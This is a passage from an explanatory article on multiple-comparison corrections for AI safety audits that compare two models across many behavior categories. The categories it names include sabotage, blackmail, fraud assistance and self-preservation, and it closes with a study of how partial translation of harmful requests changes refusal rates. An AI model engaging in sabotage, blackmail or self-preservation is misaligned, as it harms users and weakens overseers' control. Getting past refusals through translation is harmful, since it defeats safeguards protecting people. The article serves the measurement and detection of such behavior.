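Some researchers reject routine corrections. In the best-known statement of this view, *No adjustments are needed for multiple comparisons*, the epidemiologist Kenneth Rothman (1990) argues that corrections reduce false positives only by making researchers miss more real effects. He also objects to the "universal null hypothesis", the idea that chance is the first explanation to consider for everything in the data. He argues that nature follows regular laws, so scientists should expect real associations and be willing to follow leads that may turn out to be wrong. Perneger adds that researchers are rarely interested in whether all their null hypotheses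 are true at once, and that describing which tests they ran and why is generally enough.

Rothman's premise fits audits fairly well, because retraining a model probably changes almost every behavior at least slightly. But Frane points out that an estimate from a small sample can still be wrong about the size or even the direction of a small change. He also notes that, contrary to a common misunderstanding, a Bonferroni correction limits the chance of any false positive even when some of the null hypotheses are false, so it supports conclusions about individual categories as well as about the whole set. Any loosening of the threshold makes effects easier to find, so Frane's answer to missed effects is to collect a larger sample instead.

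Mark Rubin, a psychologist, argues that the need for correction depends on the claim being made. Rubin (2021), in *When to adjust alpha during multiple testing*, would correct for "at least one category got worse", but not for "every category passed" or for a claim about one particular category. Running thirty-nine other tests doesn't change the 5% chance that the fraud test gives a false positive when fraud is unchanged. Rubin (2024), in *Inconsistent Multiple Testing Corrections*, criticizes researchers who correct for a whole family of tests but draw conclusions only about individual tests. He argues that this reduces their statistical power in order to protect a joint claim they never make.

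In a review of Rubin's paper, the statistician Jelle Goeman (2022) disagrees, pointing out that the family-wise error rate covers every false claim in a study, whether or not the other null hypotheses are true. With twenty tests and no real effects, the chance of a false claim is 64%, and with two real effects it is still 60%. He also finds Rubin's rule illogical. If the largest difference in an audit were +2.6 points, in fraud, with a p-value of 0.009, the rule would let the auditor say that fraud got worse. But the auditor could not say that at least one category got worse, because the corrected p-value for that claim would be 0.37, even though it follows from the claim about fraud.

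Most of the disagreement concerns categories singled out after someone has seen the results. In *p-Hacking Inflates Type I Error Rates in the Error Statistical Approach*, Rubin (2026) disagrees with the philosopher Deborah Mayo about a researcher who runs twenty tests and reports only the significant one. Mayo counts the search as part of the test, which raises the error rate from 5% to as much as 64%. Rubin argues that it stays at 5% because the reported claim concerns only one hypothesis, but he accepts that hiding the other results can bias the broader conclusions people draw.

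How a developer chooses which results to highlight matters to the reader of a system card. If two models are identical in forty independent categories and the developer always highlights the worst significant regression, 64% of such cards will highlight a false one. Each individual test still has its stated error rate, but the reader sees only the test that the developer picked. Goeman accepts that a case can be made for leaving tests uncorrected when a study presents all its results side by side with equal emphasis. A full table of forty differences could meet that condition, but a summary that mentions only four of them doesn't.

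Choosing the categories before the audit prevents a search through many categories for significant results, but only if the auditor chooses a few. Frane finds no scientific basis for the common advice that planned tests need no correction. An auditor who plans forty tests at the 0.05 level and reports whichever are significant should still expect two false positives if there are no real effects.

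Greenland and Hofman (2019), in *Multiple comparisons controversies are about context and costs, not frequentism versus Bayesianism*, reject both extremes. They argue that the costs of the two kinds of error should determine what to correct. In their view, Bonferroni makes sense only when real effects are unlikely and a false positive is far more costly than a missed effect. That rarely describes the internal use of a safety audit. If a regression turns out to be false, the developer has wasted some time reading transcripts. If the developer misses a real one, the worse model may reach millions of users. A strict correction is therefore a poor way to decide which categories to investigate, though it is more reasonable before publicly announcing that a particular behavior got worse. (Both authors also favor hierarchical models, which estimate all the categories together.)

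### Fixing the order in advance

Drug regulators avoid much of this dispute by requiring companies to sort a clinical trial's endpoints into families before seeing the results. Endpoints are the outcomes a trial measures, such as survival or pain. The primary endpoints decide whether the trial succeeded, and the secondary ones may support further claims if it did. All the others are exploratory and, according to the FDA guidance, need no correction because companies generally don't use them to support conclusions.

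The company can also test its endpoints in a fixed order, each at the full 5% level, and stop at the first failure. This limits the chance of any false positive to 5% without a correction. The first endpoint on which the drug has no effect will give a significant result by chance only 5% of the time, and otherwise the testing stops there.

In the FDA's example, the first endpoint has a p-value of 0.59 and the second has 0.001. The second would have passed a Bonferroni correction, but under the stopping rule it doesn't count as significant because the first endpoint failed. The order of testing therefore matters a great deal, and companies often can't know the best order beforehand.

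A fixed testing order suits the claim that no category got worse. The auditor could rank the forty categories by severity and test each against the 3-point margin until one fails. The ranking doesn't make it harder to pass all forty, because a model that does so has also passed the intersection-union test. If a model fails a category, its earlier passes still count. With 950 transcripts and independent categories, an identical model would pass about ten categories on average and have a 63% chance of passing the first five. The developer could then say that the most serious categories stayed within the margin, which is more useful than a test of all forty that an identical model nearly always fails.

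An audit with an overall misalignment score could follow a formal plan that first tests whether that score stayed within a margin, then tests the serious categories in order, and treats the rest as exploratory. Anthropic already opens its summary of the Mythos 5.1 audit with overall misaligned behavior, but that doesn't fix the order of testing in advance. If the developer also wants to claim that the overall score improved, the sequence needs a separate test for that claim. Under FDA's rules, a plan that branches into two separate lines of testing has to divide the 5% error rate between them.

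An overall score can hide changes in the most important categories. The FDA warns about this for composite endpoints, which count a patient as soon as any one of several events occurs. In a kidney trial it cites, the composite consisted of death, end-stage kidney disease and a doubling of creatinine, a substance whose level in the blood rises when the kidneys fail. The doubling of creatinine made up 52% of first events and deaths made up 29%. A treatment could improve this composite by reducing the least serious event while making a more serious one more common, so the FDA wants companies to examine every component. An overall misalignment score could likewise improve because the model flatters users less, even if it also helps with fraud more often.

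Auditors should use the fixed testing order from drug trials for reassuring claims, but not when searching for regressions. The FDA wants to avoid false favorable conclusions, so it lets companies test further endpoints only after earlier ones show a significant effect. An auditor who looked for regressions only after finding a significant change in the overall score could miss them. In the invented audit, the forty differences average zero, so the auditor would stop at the first step and never test the +3.6 difference. The search for regressions should therefore cover every category, whatever the overall score shows.

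## How do Bonferroni and related corrections work, and what do they assume?

With all forty categories of the invented audit in one family, the Bonferroni threshold is 0.05/40, or 0.00125. The proof that this limits false positives takes two lines. If *m* is the number of categories, *m*₀ the number in which the models do not differ, and α the overall level, then

chance of any false positive ≤ sum of the *m*₀ separate chances

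sum of the *m*₀ separate chances ≤ *m*₀ × α/*m* ≤ α

The proof starts with Boole's inequality. The chance that at least one of several events happens can't exceed the sum of their separate chances. An audit with two false positives is counted twice in the sum, so the sum can only be too high. The proof therefore doesn't require the tests to be independent, and it holds even when categories share transcripts or judges. Hemerik (2026), in *Multiple Testing*, adds that the real error rate is lower when some categories have changed. If ten of the forty categories have, it is at most 30 × 0.00125, or 3.75%.

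A p-value of 0.00125 corresponds to 3.23 standard errors, so only the +3.6 passes. Auditors can also multiply each p-value by forty and compare the result with 0.05. This gives adjusted p-values of 0.013 for the +3.6, 0.076 for the −3.1 and 0.11 for the +3.0.

The procedure is guaranteed to produce a false positive in at most 5% of audits. This guarantee does not mean that the +3.6 has a 95% chance of being real. If the two models are identical, for example, every declared difference is false.

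Bonferroni assumes that each p-value is valid, meaning that if a category has not changed, its p-value falls below any threshold α with probability at most α. A biased judge breaks this assumption. Arawjo (2026), in *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results*, simulated many kinds of judge bias and found that ordinary tests on the raw scores gave false positives about 15% of the time instead of 5%.

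A correction doesn't fix bias in the judge. Suppose the judge in the invented audit marks the new model 1 point too harshly in an unchanged category. That bias equals one standard error and raises the chance of a false positive in that category from 0.00125 to about 0.013. If all forty categories had such a bias and were otherwise independent, the family-wise error rate would be 41%. More transcripts would make the problem worse, because they would shrink the standard error but not the bias. Arawjo's remedy is to have people label a random sample of the items and use their labels to correct the judge's bias.

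### Holm's step-down procedure

In 1979 Sture Holm published a procedure that finds every significant result Bonferroni does, and sometimes more, with no extra assumptions. The auditor sorts the p-values and compares the smallest with 0.05/40. If it passes, the auditor compares the next one with 0.05/39, then 0.05/38, and so on. The auditor stops at the first p-value that fails, and that category and all the remaining ones count as not significant.

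| Step | Difference | p-value | Threshold | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | +3.6 | 0.00032 | 0.05/40 = 0.00125 | Significant |
| 2 | −3.1 | 0.0019 | 0.05/39 = 0.00128 | Not significant, stop |
| 3 | +3.0 | 0.0027 | 0.05/38 = 0.00132 | Not reached |

Holm's procedure loosens its threshold as categories pass, but the chance of flagging any unchanged category stays at or below 5%. Suppose that ten of forty categories have really changed and thirty have not. By Boole's inequality, in at least 95% of audits none of the thirty unchanged categories has a p-value of 0.05/30 or less. In those audits, an unchanged category could pass only if the threshold rose above 0.05/30, which happens only after more than ten categories have passed. Since only ten have really changed, an unchanged category would already have had to pass at a threshold of 0.05/30 or less, which is impossible in these audits.

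In the invented audit, Holm's procedure gains almost nothing over Bonferroni, lowering the threshold for the second category only from 3.23 standard errors to 3.22. After thirty categories had shown significant differences, the threshold for the next would be 2.81, so the procedure helps most when a new model differs clearly from the old one in almost every category.

The ranking in *evalci* shows how much less strict Holm can be than Bonferroni. With 14,042 questions per model, 33 of the 36 pairs differ so clearly that Holm divides the significance threshold by only three when it reaches the remaining pairs. Those three pairs are neighbors in the ranking, separated by 0.8 to 1.3 points. A standard test on the published accuracies gives them p-values between 0.017 and 0.029, so all three would have passed without a correction. Bonferroni would multiply the smallest of these p-values by 36,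 to about 0.6, while Holm multiplies it by three, to just above 0.05.

*evalci* gives all three gaps the same Holm-adjusted p-value, 0.065, although they are not equally strong. Holm's method doesn't allow a result to have a lower adjusted p-value than a stronger result, so a weaker result often gets the same value as the next stronger one. Holm-adjusted p-values are useful for deciding whether a category meets the significance threshold, but they are a poor guide to the strength of the evidence.

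Three is also an upper bound on the number of failures, because *evalci* couldn't pair the models question by question. Answers to individual questions were not public, so it reconstructed the data from overall accuracies.

### Šidák's formula and intervals that hold together

If the tests are independent, the exact threshold is slightly looser than Bonferroni's. The auditor needs a level *c* at which all forty unchanged categories avoid a false positive 95% of the time, so (1 − *c*)⁴⁰ = 0.95. In general,

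*c* = 1 − (1 − α)^(1/*m*)

This is Šidák's formula. For forty categories it gives 0.00128, or 3.22 standard errors.

Hemerik warns that Šidák's formula can allow too many false positives when p-values are negatively correlated. This is less of a concern for an audit because Šidák proved in 1967 that the formula controls false positives under any correlation when the tests are two-sided and the errors are normally distributed. The gain over Bonferroni is so small that the choice between them hardly matters.

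The same arithmetic applies to the intervals in a chart. If the errors are independent, forty ordinary 95% intervals all contain the true differences in only 13% of audits. For all forty to contain them in 95% of audits, the auditor extends each interval 3.23 standard errors on either side of the estimate instead of 1.96, which makes each one a 99.875% interval.

| Difference (points) | Ordinary 95% interval | Interval that holds with the other 39 |
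|---|---|---|
| +3.6 | 1.6 to 5.6 | 0.4 to 6.8 |
| −3.1 | −5.1 to −1.1 | −6.3 to 0.1 |
| +3.0 | 1.0 to 5.0 | −0.2 to 6.2 |

Statisticians call these simultaneous confidence intervals. A reader can pick out the most alarming category on the chart and use its interval without further correction. But the intervals are 65% wider, and restoring the original width would take 2.7 times as many transcripts.

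Widening the intervals by 65% works only if the chart shows differences between the models. Anthropic's charts show a separate interval for each model, so a reader can't simply widen those and check for overlap. Holm's procedure has no equally simple set of matching intervals, which is a good reason to prefer Bonferroni or Šidák when the chart is the main result.

### Resampling whole scenarios

The Bonferroni correction has to allow for the worst possible dependence among errors in the forty tests. An auditor who has the individual transcripts can measure that dependence instead. Peter Westfall and Stanley Young described how to do this in 1993, and Joseph Romano and Michael Wolf developed a related step-down method in 2005.

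Suppose both models faced the same 950 scenarios. The auditor makes a table with a row for each scenario and a column for each category, and fills each cell with the new model's mark minus the old model's.

1. Divide each category's average difference by its standard error. For the worst category in the invented audit, this standardized difference is 3.6.
2. Toss a coin for each scenario. On tails, swap the two models' labels, which reverses the sign of all forty entries in that row.
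3. Recompute the forty standardized differences and record only the largest, ignoring its sign.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 thousands of times. The threshold is the value that 95% of the recorded maxima do not exceed.
5. Declare every category whose original standardized difference is above the threshold. Remove those categories from the table and start again from step 2, until no more pass.

The swaps remove any consistent difference between the models but keep the correlations, so the recorded maxima show how large the biggest of forty differences tends to be by chance. If a scenario has several sessions, the auditor swaps them together to account for clustering.

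The bootstrap version, often named after Romano and Wolf, uses random draws instead of coin tosses. The auditor subtracts each category's average from its column, so that no category shows a difference on average, and then draws 950 whole rows at random with replacement.

Resampling gains power over Bonferroni when one transcript is scored on many categories. Three categories that rise and fall together, such as fraud, misuse and general misalignment, are little more likely than one category to produce a large difference by chance, so the largest of the forty differences tends to be smaller than Bonferroni allows for. The table shows the thresholds that resampling would approach in the first round if the errors were normally distributed.

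| Relation between the forty errors | Threshold (standard errors) | Significant differences |
|---|---|---|
| Unknown (Bonferroni) | 3.23 | +3.6 |
| Independent | 3.22 | +3.6 |
| Correlation of 0.26 between every pair | 3.19 | +3.6 |
| Correlation of 0.5 between every pair | 3.08 | +3.6, −3.1 |
| Eight groups of five, with identical errors within each group | 2.73 | +3.6, −3.1, +3.0 |

Resampling gains little over Bonferroni unless the correlations are strong. Sunkavalli found a correlation of 0.26 between language-model judges' errors on different essay criteria, and at that level resampling would gain almost nothing. Anthropic's metrics are probably more strongly correlated than that, since several of them overlap by design, but only someone with the transcripts can check. Strong dependence can make a large difference. In a riboflavin production dataset that Hemerik analyzes, Holm's procedure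 yields 53 significant results and resampling yields 74.

In theory, it is hard to do much better than the Westfall–Young procedure. *Asymptotic optimality of the Westfall–Young permutation procedure for multiple testing under dependence* (2011) shows that, under certain conditions and with enough data, its threshold approaches the one an analyst would choose if the dependence were known exactly. Forty categories are also few for this literature. *Gaussian approximations and multiplier bootstrap for maxima of sums* (2012) proves that a related step-down bootstrap still controls the family-wise error rate when the number of tests grows far faster than the sample size.

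Resampling needs an assumption that Bonferroni doesn't. *High-dimensional simultaneous inference with the bootstrap* (2016) gives the standard one, subset pivotality. In an audit, this means that chance errors in the unchanged categories must behave the same way whether or not other categories have changed. The assumption could fail if, for example, the new model refuses more often, which shortens its transcripts enough to change the judge's errors on unrelated categories. The bootstrap version is also only approximate, and it can be very inaccurate when a category has just a few positive marks.

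### Behaviors that almost never happen

The invented audit has misconduct rates near 5%, or about 95 marked transcripts per category across both models. For sabotage or blackmail, an audit might find only two cases in total. Even if both came from the new model, the most lopsided split possible, they would be very weak evidence that the models differ.

*Identifying Higher-order Combinations of Binary Features* (2014) gives a formula for the smallest p-value that Fisher's exact test, a standard test for comparing small counts, can produce. Two events can be placed among 1,900 transcripts in 1,804,050 ways, and in 450,775 of these, about a quarter, both fall among the new model's 950. Doubling that fraction to allow for a difference in either direction gives a minimum p-value of 0.50.

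Each additional event roughly halves the smallest possible p-value.

| Events in both models together | Smallest possible p-value | Can pass Bonferroni for forty categories? |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.50 | No |
| 6 | 0.03 | No |
| 10 | 0.0019 | No |
| 11 | 0.0009 | Yes |

A category with ten events or fewer therefore can't produce a false positive at the 0.00125 level, yet Bonferroni still counts it and makes the threshold stricter for the others. In 1990 the statistician Robert Tarone proposed leaving such categories out of the count. *Significant Subgraph Mining with Multiple Testing Correction* (2014) explains that this is safe because a test that can never be significant adds nothing to the family-wise error rate. The auditor also isn't picking favorable results, because the decision depends only on the total number of events, not on which model produced them.

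Tarone's rule sets the threshold at 0.05/*k*, where *k* is the smallest number for which no more than *k* categories could possibly reach a p-value that low. Suppose 25 of the forty categories had at most six events each and the other 15 stayed near 5%. At *k* = 15 the threshold is 0.0033, which all 15 common categories can reach and none of the rare ones can, so the condition holds. At *k* = 14, 15 categories could still pass, which is one too many. The auditor therefore divides by 15 instead of 40, and the difference needed for significance in a common category falls from 3.23 points to 2.94. If the three largest differences, +3.6, −3.1 and +3.0, are all in common categories, all three are significant.

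Under this rule, raising the overall significance level can make a significant result non-significant. *Familywise Error Rate Controlling Procedures for Discrete Data* (Zhu and Guo, 2017) calls this flaw a lack of α-consistency. If the 25 rare categories had nine events each, a common category with a p-value of 0.0037 would pass at an overall level of 5.7% but fail at 5.8%. At the higher level, the rare categories become testable at *k* = 15, so the auditor has to move up to *k* = 16.

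Zhu and Guo work on clinical safety data, where researchers likewise compare counts of many rare events. Their method avoids the flaw and rejects every hypothesis that Tarone's does, sometimes more. To adjust a p-value, they add up each category's chance of producing a p-value at least that small if nothing had changed. For the +3.0, each of the 15 common categories contributes about 0.0027 and the rare ones contribute nothing, so the adjusted p-value is about 0.04.

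Leaving out the rare categories makes regressions in the common ones easier to detect, but the test then can't detect a regression in a rare category. Even six cases of sabotage against none would not count as significant. Some of the rarest behaviors are also the most serious, so an audit should report their raw counts and have people read the transcripts.

### How the corrections perform on model evaluations

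In 2026 several researchers tested these methods in comparisons of many language models on one score. Only part of their evidence applies to safety audits, which compare two models on many scores.

The broadest test is Arawjo's, which accompanies the evalstats software package. Arawjo compared eleven strategies, including no correction, on simulated evaluations with 3 to 20 models and 15 to 1,000 items, running 500 simulations in each setting. Power here means the chance that the truly best model comes out significantly different from every other model.

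| Correction | Family-wise error rate, pass/fail scores | Power, pass/fail scores | Family-wise error rate, continuous scores | Power, continuous scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bonferroni | 2.3% | 21.0% | 3.1% | 39.3% |
| Holm | 2.3% | 21.9% | 3.1% | 40.5% |
| Shaffer | 2.3% | 22.8% | 3.1% | 41.6% |
| Romano–Wolf | 3.5% | 22.8% | 4.0% | 41.5% |
| Westfall–Young | 4.6% | 22.9% | 4.9% | 41.6% |

All five kept the average error rate below 5%, and the most powerful had only about two percentage points more power than Bonferroni. The Benjamini-Hochberg procedure had more power than any of them, but it controls a different error rate. Westfall–Young's error rate came closest to the 5% limit, but it exceeded the limit in some cases, reaching 6.9% on pass/fail scores with 50 items. It also took far longer to run than Romano–Wolf.

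Arawjo recommends Romano–Wolf for evaluations with at least 30 items and Shaffer's procedure for smaller ones. Shaffer's procedure uses logical links between comparisons. If models A and B are equal and B and C are equal, then A and C must be equal too, so some combinations of true and false hypotheses are impossible. Behavior categories have no such links, since a model can get worse at refusing fraud and stay the same on sycophancy. Without these links, Shaffer's procedure is identical to Holm's, so an auditor should use Holm's instead.

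Arawjo found that Romano–Wolf can produce too many false positives on very lopsided pass/fail data, and advises against it if any group has fewer than five cases of the rarer outcome. Simultaneous intervals built by a similar bootstrap method did much worse. In the worst setting, all the intervals contained their true values at once only 3% of the time, instead of the intended 95%. Šidák's intervals did so at least 89.7% of the time in every setting. These warnings apply directly to safety audits because many categories will have that few failures, which is rare in evaluations of ability.

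Mandujano Reyes tested the corrections on a smaller scale. In the simulation of four equal models, Bonferroni reduced the chance of a false positive from 19% to 4.2%. Mandujano Reyes then compared six real models on 1,497 questions from MMLU-Pro, a test of knowledge and reasoning. Their accuracies ranged from 23.8% to 29.1%. Five of the 15 pairs differed significantly without a correction, and three still did with either Bonferroni or Holm. Under another equally reasonable statistical model, the p-value for one of those three was 0.0034, just above the Bonferroni threshold of 0.0033.

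Bonferroni and Holm use only the p-values, so their guarantees are the same for forty categories as for 15 pairs of models. The power figures transfer less well because they depend on how the comparisons are correlated. Two comparisons that share a model are correlated in a fairly predictable way, but the correlation between two behavior categories could be anything from negligible to almost perfect. Two percentage points is therefore not a reliable estimate of how much power resampling would add in an audit.

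An auditor with access to the transcripts could use Romano–Wolf for the common categories and Holm's procedure with Tarone's refinement for the rare ones. The auditor would have to divide the 5% error rate between these two families before seeing which model did worse.

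## What does controlling the false discovery rate promise?

Bonferroni, Holm and the resampling methods limit the chance of even one false positive. But an auditor who is only deciding which transcripts to read can accept an occasional false lead, as long as most leads are good. In *Controlling the False Discovery Rate*, Benjamini and Hochberg (1995) proposed a looser standard that suits this kind of screening. Their false discovery rate is the expected share of false positives among the differences an analyst declares real, with the share counted as zero when the analyst declares none.

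To keep this rate at 5% in the invented audit, the auditor sorts the forty p-values from smallest to largest. The first gets a threshold of 1/40 of 0.05, the second 2/40 of 0.05, and so on. The auditor finds the last p-value in the list that is at or below its threshold, then declares that category and every category before it in the list.

| Rank | Difference | p-value | Threshold | False positives expected at this cutoff | Divided by the number declared |
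|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | +3.6 | 0.00032 | 0.00125 | 0.01 | 1% |
| 2 | −3.1 | 0.0019 | 0.0025 | 0.08 | 4% |
| 3 | +3.0 | 0.0027 | 0.00375 | 0.11 | 4% |
| 4 | −2.4 | 0.016 | 0.005 | 0.7 | 16% |
| 5 | −2.2 | 0.028 | 0.00625 | 1.1 | 22% |
| 6 | +2.1 | 0.036 | 0.0075 | 1.4 | 24% |
| 7 | −2.0 | 0.046 | 0.00875 | 1.8 | 26% |

The third p-value is the last to pass, so the auditor declares +3.6, −3.1 and +3.0. Bonferroni found only the first.

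The last two columns show why the thresholds rise. If the auditor declares a change in every category with a p-value of 0.0027 or less, forty unchanged categories would produce 0.11 false positives on average, which is 4% of the three changes declared. Also declaring a change in the category at −2.4 would raise that percentage to 16%. Benjamini and Hochberg show that their procedure always picks the loosest cutoff at which this percentage stays at or below the chosen level.

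Holm's procedure stops at the first p-value that misses its threshold. With this one, the auditor finds the last p-value that meets its threshold and declares every result up to and including it. If the p-value for the −3.1 had been 0.003, the +3.0 would have moved up to second place and missed the threshold there, 0.0025. The auditor would still have declared both, because 0.003 is below the third threshold.

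With independent tests, the false discovery rate is at most 5% times the share of categories that have not changed. If ten of the forty categories have changed, the limit is 3.75%. If none has changed, every declared difference is false, so the false discovery rate equals the family-wise error rate, and the auditor declares any difference in at most 5% of audits.

### Which condition can an audit defend?

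The 1995 proof assumes that the tests are independent, which an auditor can't assume when every category is scored on the same transcripts. Benjamini and Yekutieli (2001), in *The Control of the False Discovery Rate in Multiple Testing under Dependency*, proved that the procedure also controls the false discovery rate under a form of positive dependence. Roughly, when chance raises the result in an unchanged category, high results in other categories must not become less likely. If the errors are normally distributed and the auditor tests only for worsening, this condition holds as long as no unchanged category's error is negatively correlated with any other category's. The errors of two categories that have both changed can be correlated in any way.

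Benjamini and Yekutieli had clinical trials in mind, where a patient in poor health tends to do badly on every outcome. Similarly, one bad transcript can raise several harm scores at once.

Trade-offs between categories can violate the condition. If the target refuses a borderline request, its score for cooperation with misuse goes down and its score for over-refusal may go up. A batch that happens to have many refusals will make the new model look better in one category and worse in the other. Reversing the sign of the over-refusal scores would make the correlation positive, but the auditor would then be testing whether over-refusal had improved.

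The invented audit uses two-sided tests, which look for changes in either direction. Positive dependence is harder to establish for these tests, even when every correlation is positive. Statisticians long believed that the procedure still controlled the false discovery rate when errors were normally distributed. In *Discovering the false discovery rate*, Benjamini (2010) called the evidence from theory and simulation convincing.

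In July 2026, *The Benjamini–Hochberg Procedure Can Fail to Control the FDR* (Dobriban, 2026) disproved this with a counterexample that GPT-5.6 Pro had found in about 90 minutes. In the counterexample, 96% of the hypotheses involve no real change, and a shared error shifts their results in one direction and the real differences in the other. When the error makes the real differences look larger, more of them pass, which loosens the thresholds while the same error is also moving the unchanged results away from zero. At a nominal level of 1%, the false discovery rate exceeds 1.04%.

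That excess is tiny, but Lei (2026) found larger ones in *How Much Can Gaussian Dependence Inflate the Benjamini-Hochberg Procedure's FDR?* At a nominal 5%, the worst-case false discovery rate is at least 6.3% for two-sided tests and 8.1% for one-sided tests. In the one-sided example, results with no real difference rise and fall together while those with real differences move the opposite way, much like a trade-off. Both figures come from examples with a very large number of hypotheses, so they don't show how high the rate could be with forty categories.

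Benjamini and Yekutieli also gave a version that works under any dependence. For forty categories, it divides every threshold by

1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/40 = 4.28

The first threshold falls to 0.00029. The category at +3.6 has a p-value of 0.00032, slightly too high to pass, and no later category passes its threshold either, so the auditor declares no discoveries.

Without this division, some kinds of dependence could raise the false discovery rate to 4.28 × 5%, or about 21%. *False discovery rate control with compound p-values* (2025) credits Guo and Rao with a construction showing that this general bound can't be lowered. Nothing suggests that false discovery rates in audits come close to it.

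Like the Benjamini–Yekutieli version, Bonferroni makes no assumption about dependence, but it does declare the +3.6 significant. Any method that controls the family-wise error rate also controls the false discovery rate, so here Bonferroni gives a stronger guarantee and detects more differences. With forty categories, the Benjamini–Yekutieli version can detect more than Bonferroni only when at least five categories differ clearly.

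An auditor who will not assume anything about the correlations should therefore use Holm's procedure for an audit like this one. Positive dependence is plausible for a one-sided search within a group of related harms, but not for a whole audit that includes over-refusal. An auditor can still run the original procedure on the whole audit if the report describes the 5% limit as approximate. The known excess over that limit is one to three percentage points, which is probably a smaller problem than a biased judge.

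### What the 5% does not cover

Controlling the false discovery rate at 5% limits the average share of declared differences that are false over many audits run in the same way, counting audits that declare nothing as zero. In a single audit that declares three differences, the false share must be zero, one third, two thirds or all, so it can't be 5%. The statistician Ernst Wit, in a published comment on Benjamini's article, warns against reading the rate as the expected share of errors in a list one already has.

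The average share of false findings can be acceptable even when some lists contain many false findings. In the earlier case of two identical models whose forty errors fall into eight groups of five, the procedure declares nothing in 95% of audits. In the other 5%, it declares at least five differences, all of them false. *Controlling false discovery proportion in identification of drug-related adverse events* (2019) addresses this problem in drug trials by controlling the actual share of false findings instead of its average.

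The 5% also applies to the list as a whole, and the weakest finding on the list is more likely to be false than that. *A note on the false discovery rate and inconsistent comparisons between experiments* (Higdon, van Belle and Kolker, 2008) gives an example in which the overall rate was 5% but the rate for findings right at the cutoff was between 10% and 12%. The +3.0 is therefore more likely to be a false finding than the +3.6.

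The guarantee also doesn't carry over to part of a list. The invented audit's list contains two regressions and one improvement, and the 5% applies to all three together. Someone who reads only the regressions has no such assurance about those two. The auditor can fix this by testing only for worsening from the start, which halves the regressions' p-values. The procedure then declares the same two regressions, +3.6 and +3.0, and the false discovery rate refers only to regressions.

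### How other categories change the result

Benjamini and Hochberg illustrated their method with a trial that compared two heart attack treatments on 15 cardiac and other events. The difference in deaths had a p-value of 0.0095, which was above the Bonferroni threshold of 0.0033. Under their procedure, the difference was significant because its p-value was the fourth smallest, which raised its threshold to 0.0133. The three smaller p-values were for allergic reactions and two kinds of bleeding, which the new treatment had also reduced. If those three outcomes had shown no difference, the difference in deaths would not have been significant, even with the same p-value.

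The biostatistician Vernon Farewell objected to this example in the discussion of Benjamini's article. Death is perhaps the most important outcome a trial can measure, and he asked why a conclusion about it should depend on the results for other outcomes.

The same thing can happen in an audit. Suppose the auditor adds 20 style traits, such as warmth and answer length, bringing the total to 60 categories, and the new model obviously differs in all 20. The category at −2.4 then moves from 4th place to 24th, and its threshold rises from 0.005 to 24/60 of 0.05, or 0.02. It now counts as a discovery, although its p-value is still 0.016.

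This padding makes false alarms about harms much more likely. Suppose that none of the forty original categories has really changed and that their errors are independent. Adding the 20 style traits to the test raises the chance of at least one false positive from 5% to about 51%. The false discovery rate in the larger test is only 3.3%, because one false finding among 21 is a small share. But any false finding is about one of the original forty categories, and that category may be fraud or sabotage.

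An auditor should therefore test style traits and harms as separate families. Anthropic's audit includes ten character traits, and a developer may change some of these on purpose. Those changes should not make it easier to declare that a model's willingness to help with fraud has changed.

Padding can also hide a regression. If the auditor instead adds 16 categories with no significant differences, the third threshold falls just below 0.0027. Both the +3.0 and the −3.1 then drop off the list, leaving only the +3.6.

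If new categories contain the same proportion of clear differences as the old ones, adding them leaves the Benjamini–Hochberg cutoff about the same. Benjamini and Yekutieli give an example from a study of childhood exposure to lead, which had 35 outcomes in three families. A family-wise method found six effects when applied to each family separately but only two when applied to all the outcomes together. The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure found nine either way.

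The proportion of clear differences matters when readers compare one audit with another. Higdon and colleagues analyzed a drug's effect on gene activity in the livers of normal and mutant mice. At a false discovery rate of 5%, they found 8,669 affected genes in the normal mice and 16 in the mutants. One gene, *Per3*, counted as affected in the normal mice with a p-value of 0.007 but not in the mutants with a p-value of 0.00003, even though the measured change was larger in the mutants. For the same reason, a category that counts as a regression in one release but not in the next may have worsened more in the second, so readers need the differences and standard errors to compare the two.

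### Weights and groups

The standard procedure gives a regression in sabotage the same weight as a regression in politeness. Benjamini describes variants that give hypotheses different weights, based on their importance or on how likely they are to show an effect. In one common version, the auditor chooses the weights before seeing the results and makes them average 1. The auditor then divides each p-value by its category's weight and runs the standard procedure.

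Suppose the ten severe categories get a weight of 2.5 and the thirty minor ones get 0.5. If only one category differs, the auditor can declare it at 2.96 points if it is severe or 3.42 if it is minor, instead of 3.23 for either. If +3.6 and +3.0 are both in severe categories and −3.1 is in a minor one, the auditor declares the two regressions but not the improvement, which narrowly misses the threshold. The weights also make false alarms about severe categories more likely, which may be acceptable if the next step is to read transcripts.

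Drug trials face a similar problem with side effects, which fall into groups such as disorders of the skin or the digestive system. Mehrotra and Heyse published the Double FDR method in 2004 and illustrated it with three vaccine trials. According to the documentation for the statistics program JMP, the method makes a side effect easier or harder to flag depending on whether related side effects also differ between the treatments. The original version adjusts the p-values twice, once within groups and once between them, and uses simulations to control the error rate. Mehrotra and Adewale later replaced the simulations with a third adjustment.

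The later version uses adjusted p-values. A category's adjusted p-value is the lowest false discovery rate at which the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure would declare it. The method has three steps:

1. Adjust the p-values within each group, and let the smallest one represent the group.
2. Run the procedure on the representatives, and keep the groups that pass.
3. Put all categories from those groups into one list, and run the procedure again.

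Suppose the invented audit has eight groups of five categories, with the three significant regressions in a misuse group and the four significant improvements in an honesty group. The two groups have representative p-values of 0.0016 and about 0.01, and both pass. That leaves ten categories for the final step. The category at −2.4 ranks fourth among them, and its threshold is 4/10 of 0.05, or 0.02, so the auditor declares it along with the original three. If the seven differences were spread over seven groups, the method would declare only the original three.

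Grouping helps when related categories tend to change together. Cavadino et al. (2018) applied the later version to medications taken in pregnancy, reasoning that similar drugs are likely to cause similar birth defects. The same reasoning is plausible for types of misuse, but less convincing for a loose collection such as Anthropic's "other concerning behavior", which ranges from whistleblowing to self-preservation. As with any family of tests, the auditor has to choose the groups before seeing the results.

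### How 2026 studies use the procedure

Zhou, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *Component Translation and Judge-Labelled Refusal*, tested how translating part of a harmful request affects refusals. For each of 190 requests, they compared a version that translated the words asking for something with one that translated the words describing the harmful act. Translating the asking words led to about 5.3 percentage points more refusals than translating the description for Gemini 2.5 Flash in Spanish and Chinese and for DeepSeek in Spanish. For DeepSeek in Chinese, the two versions had almost the same refusal rate.

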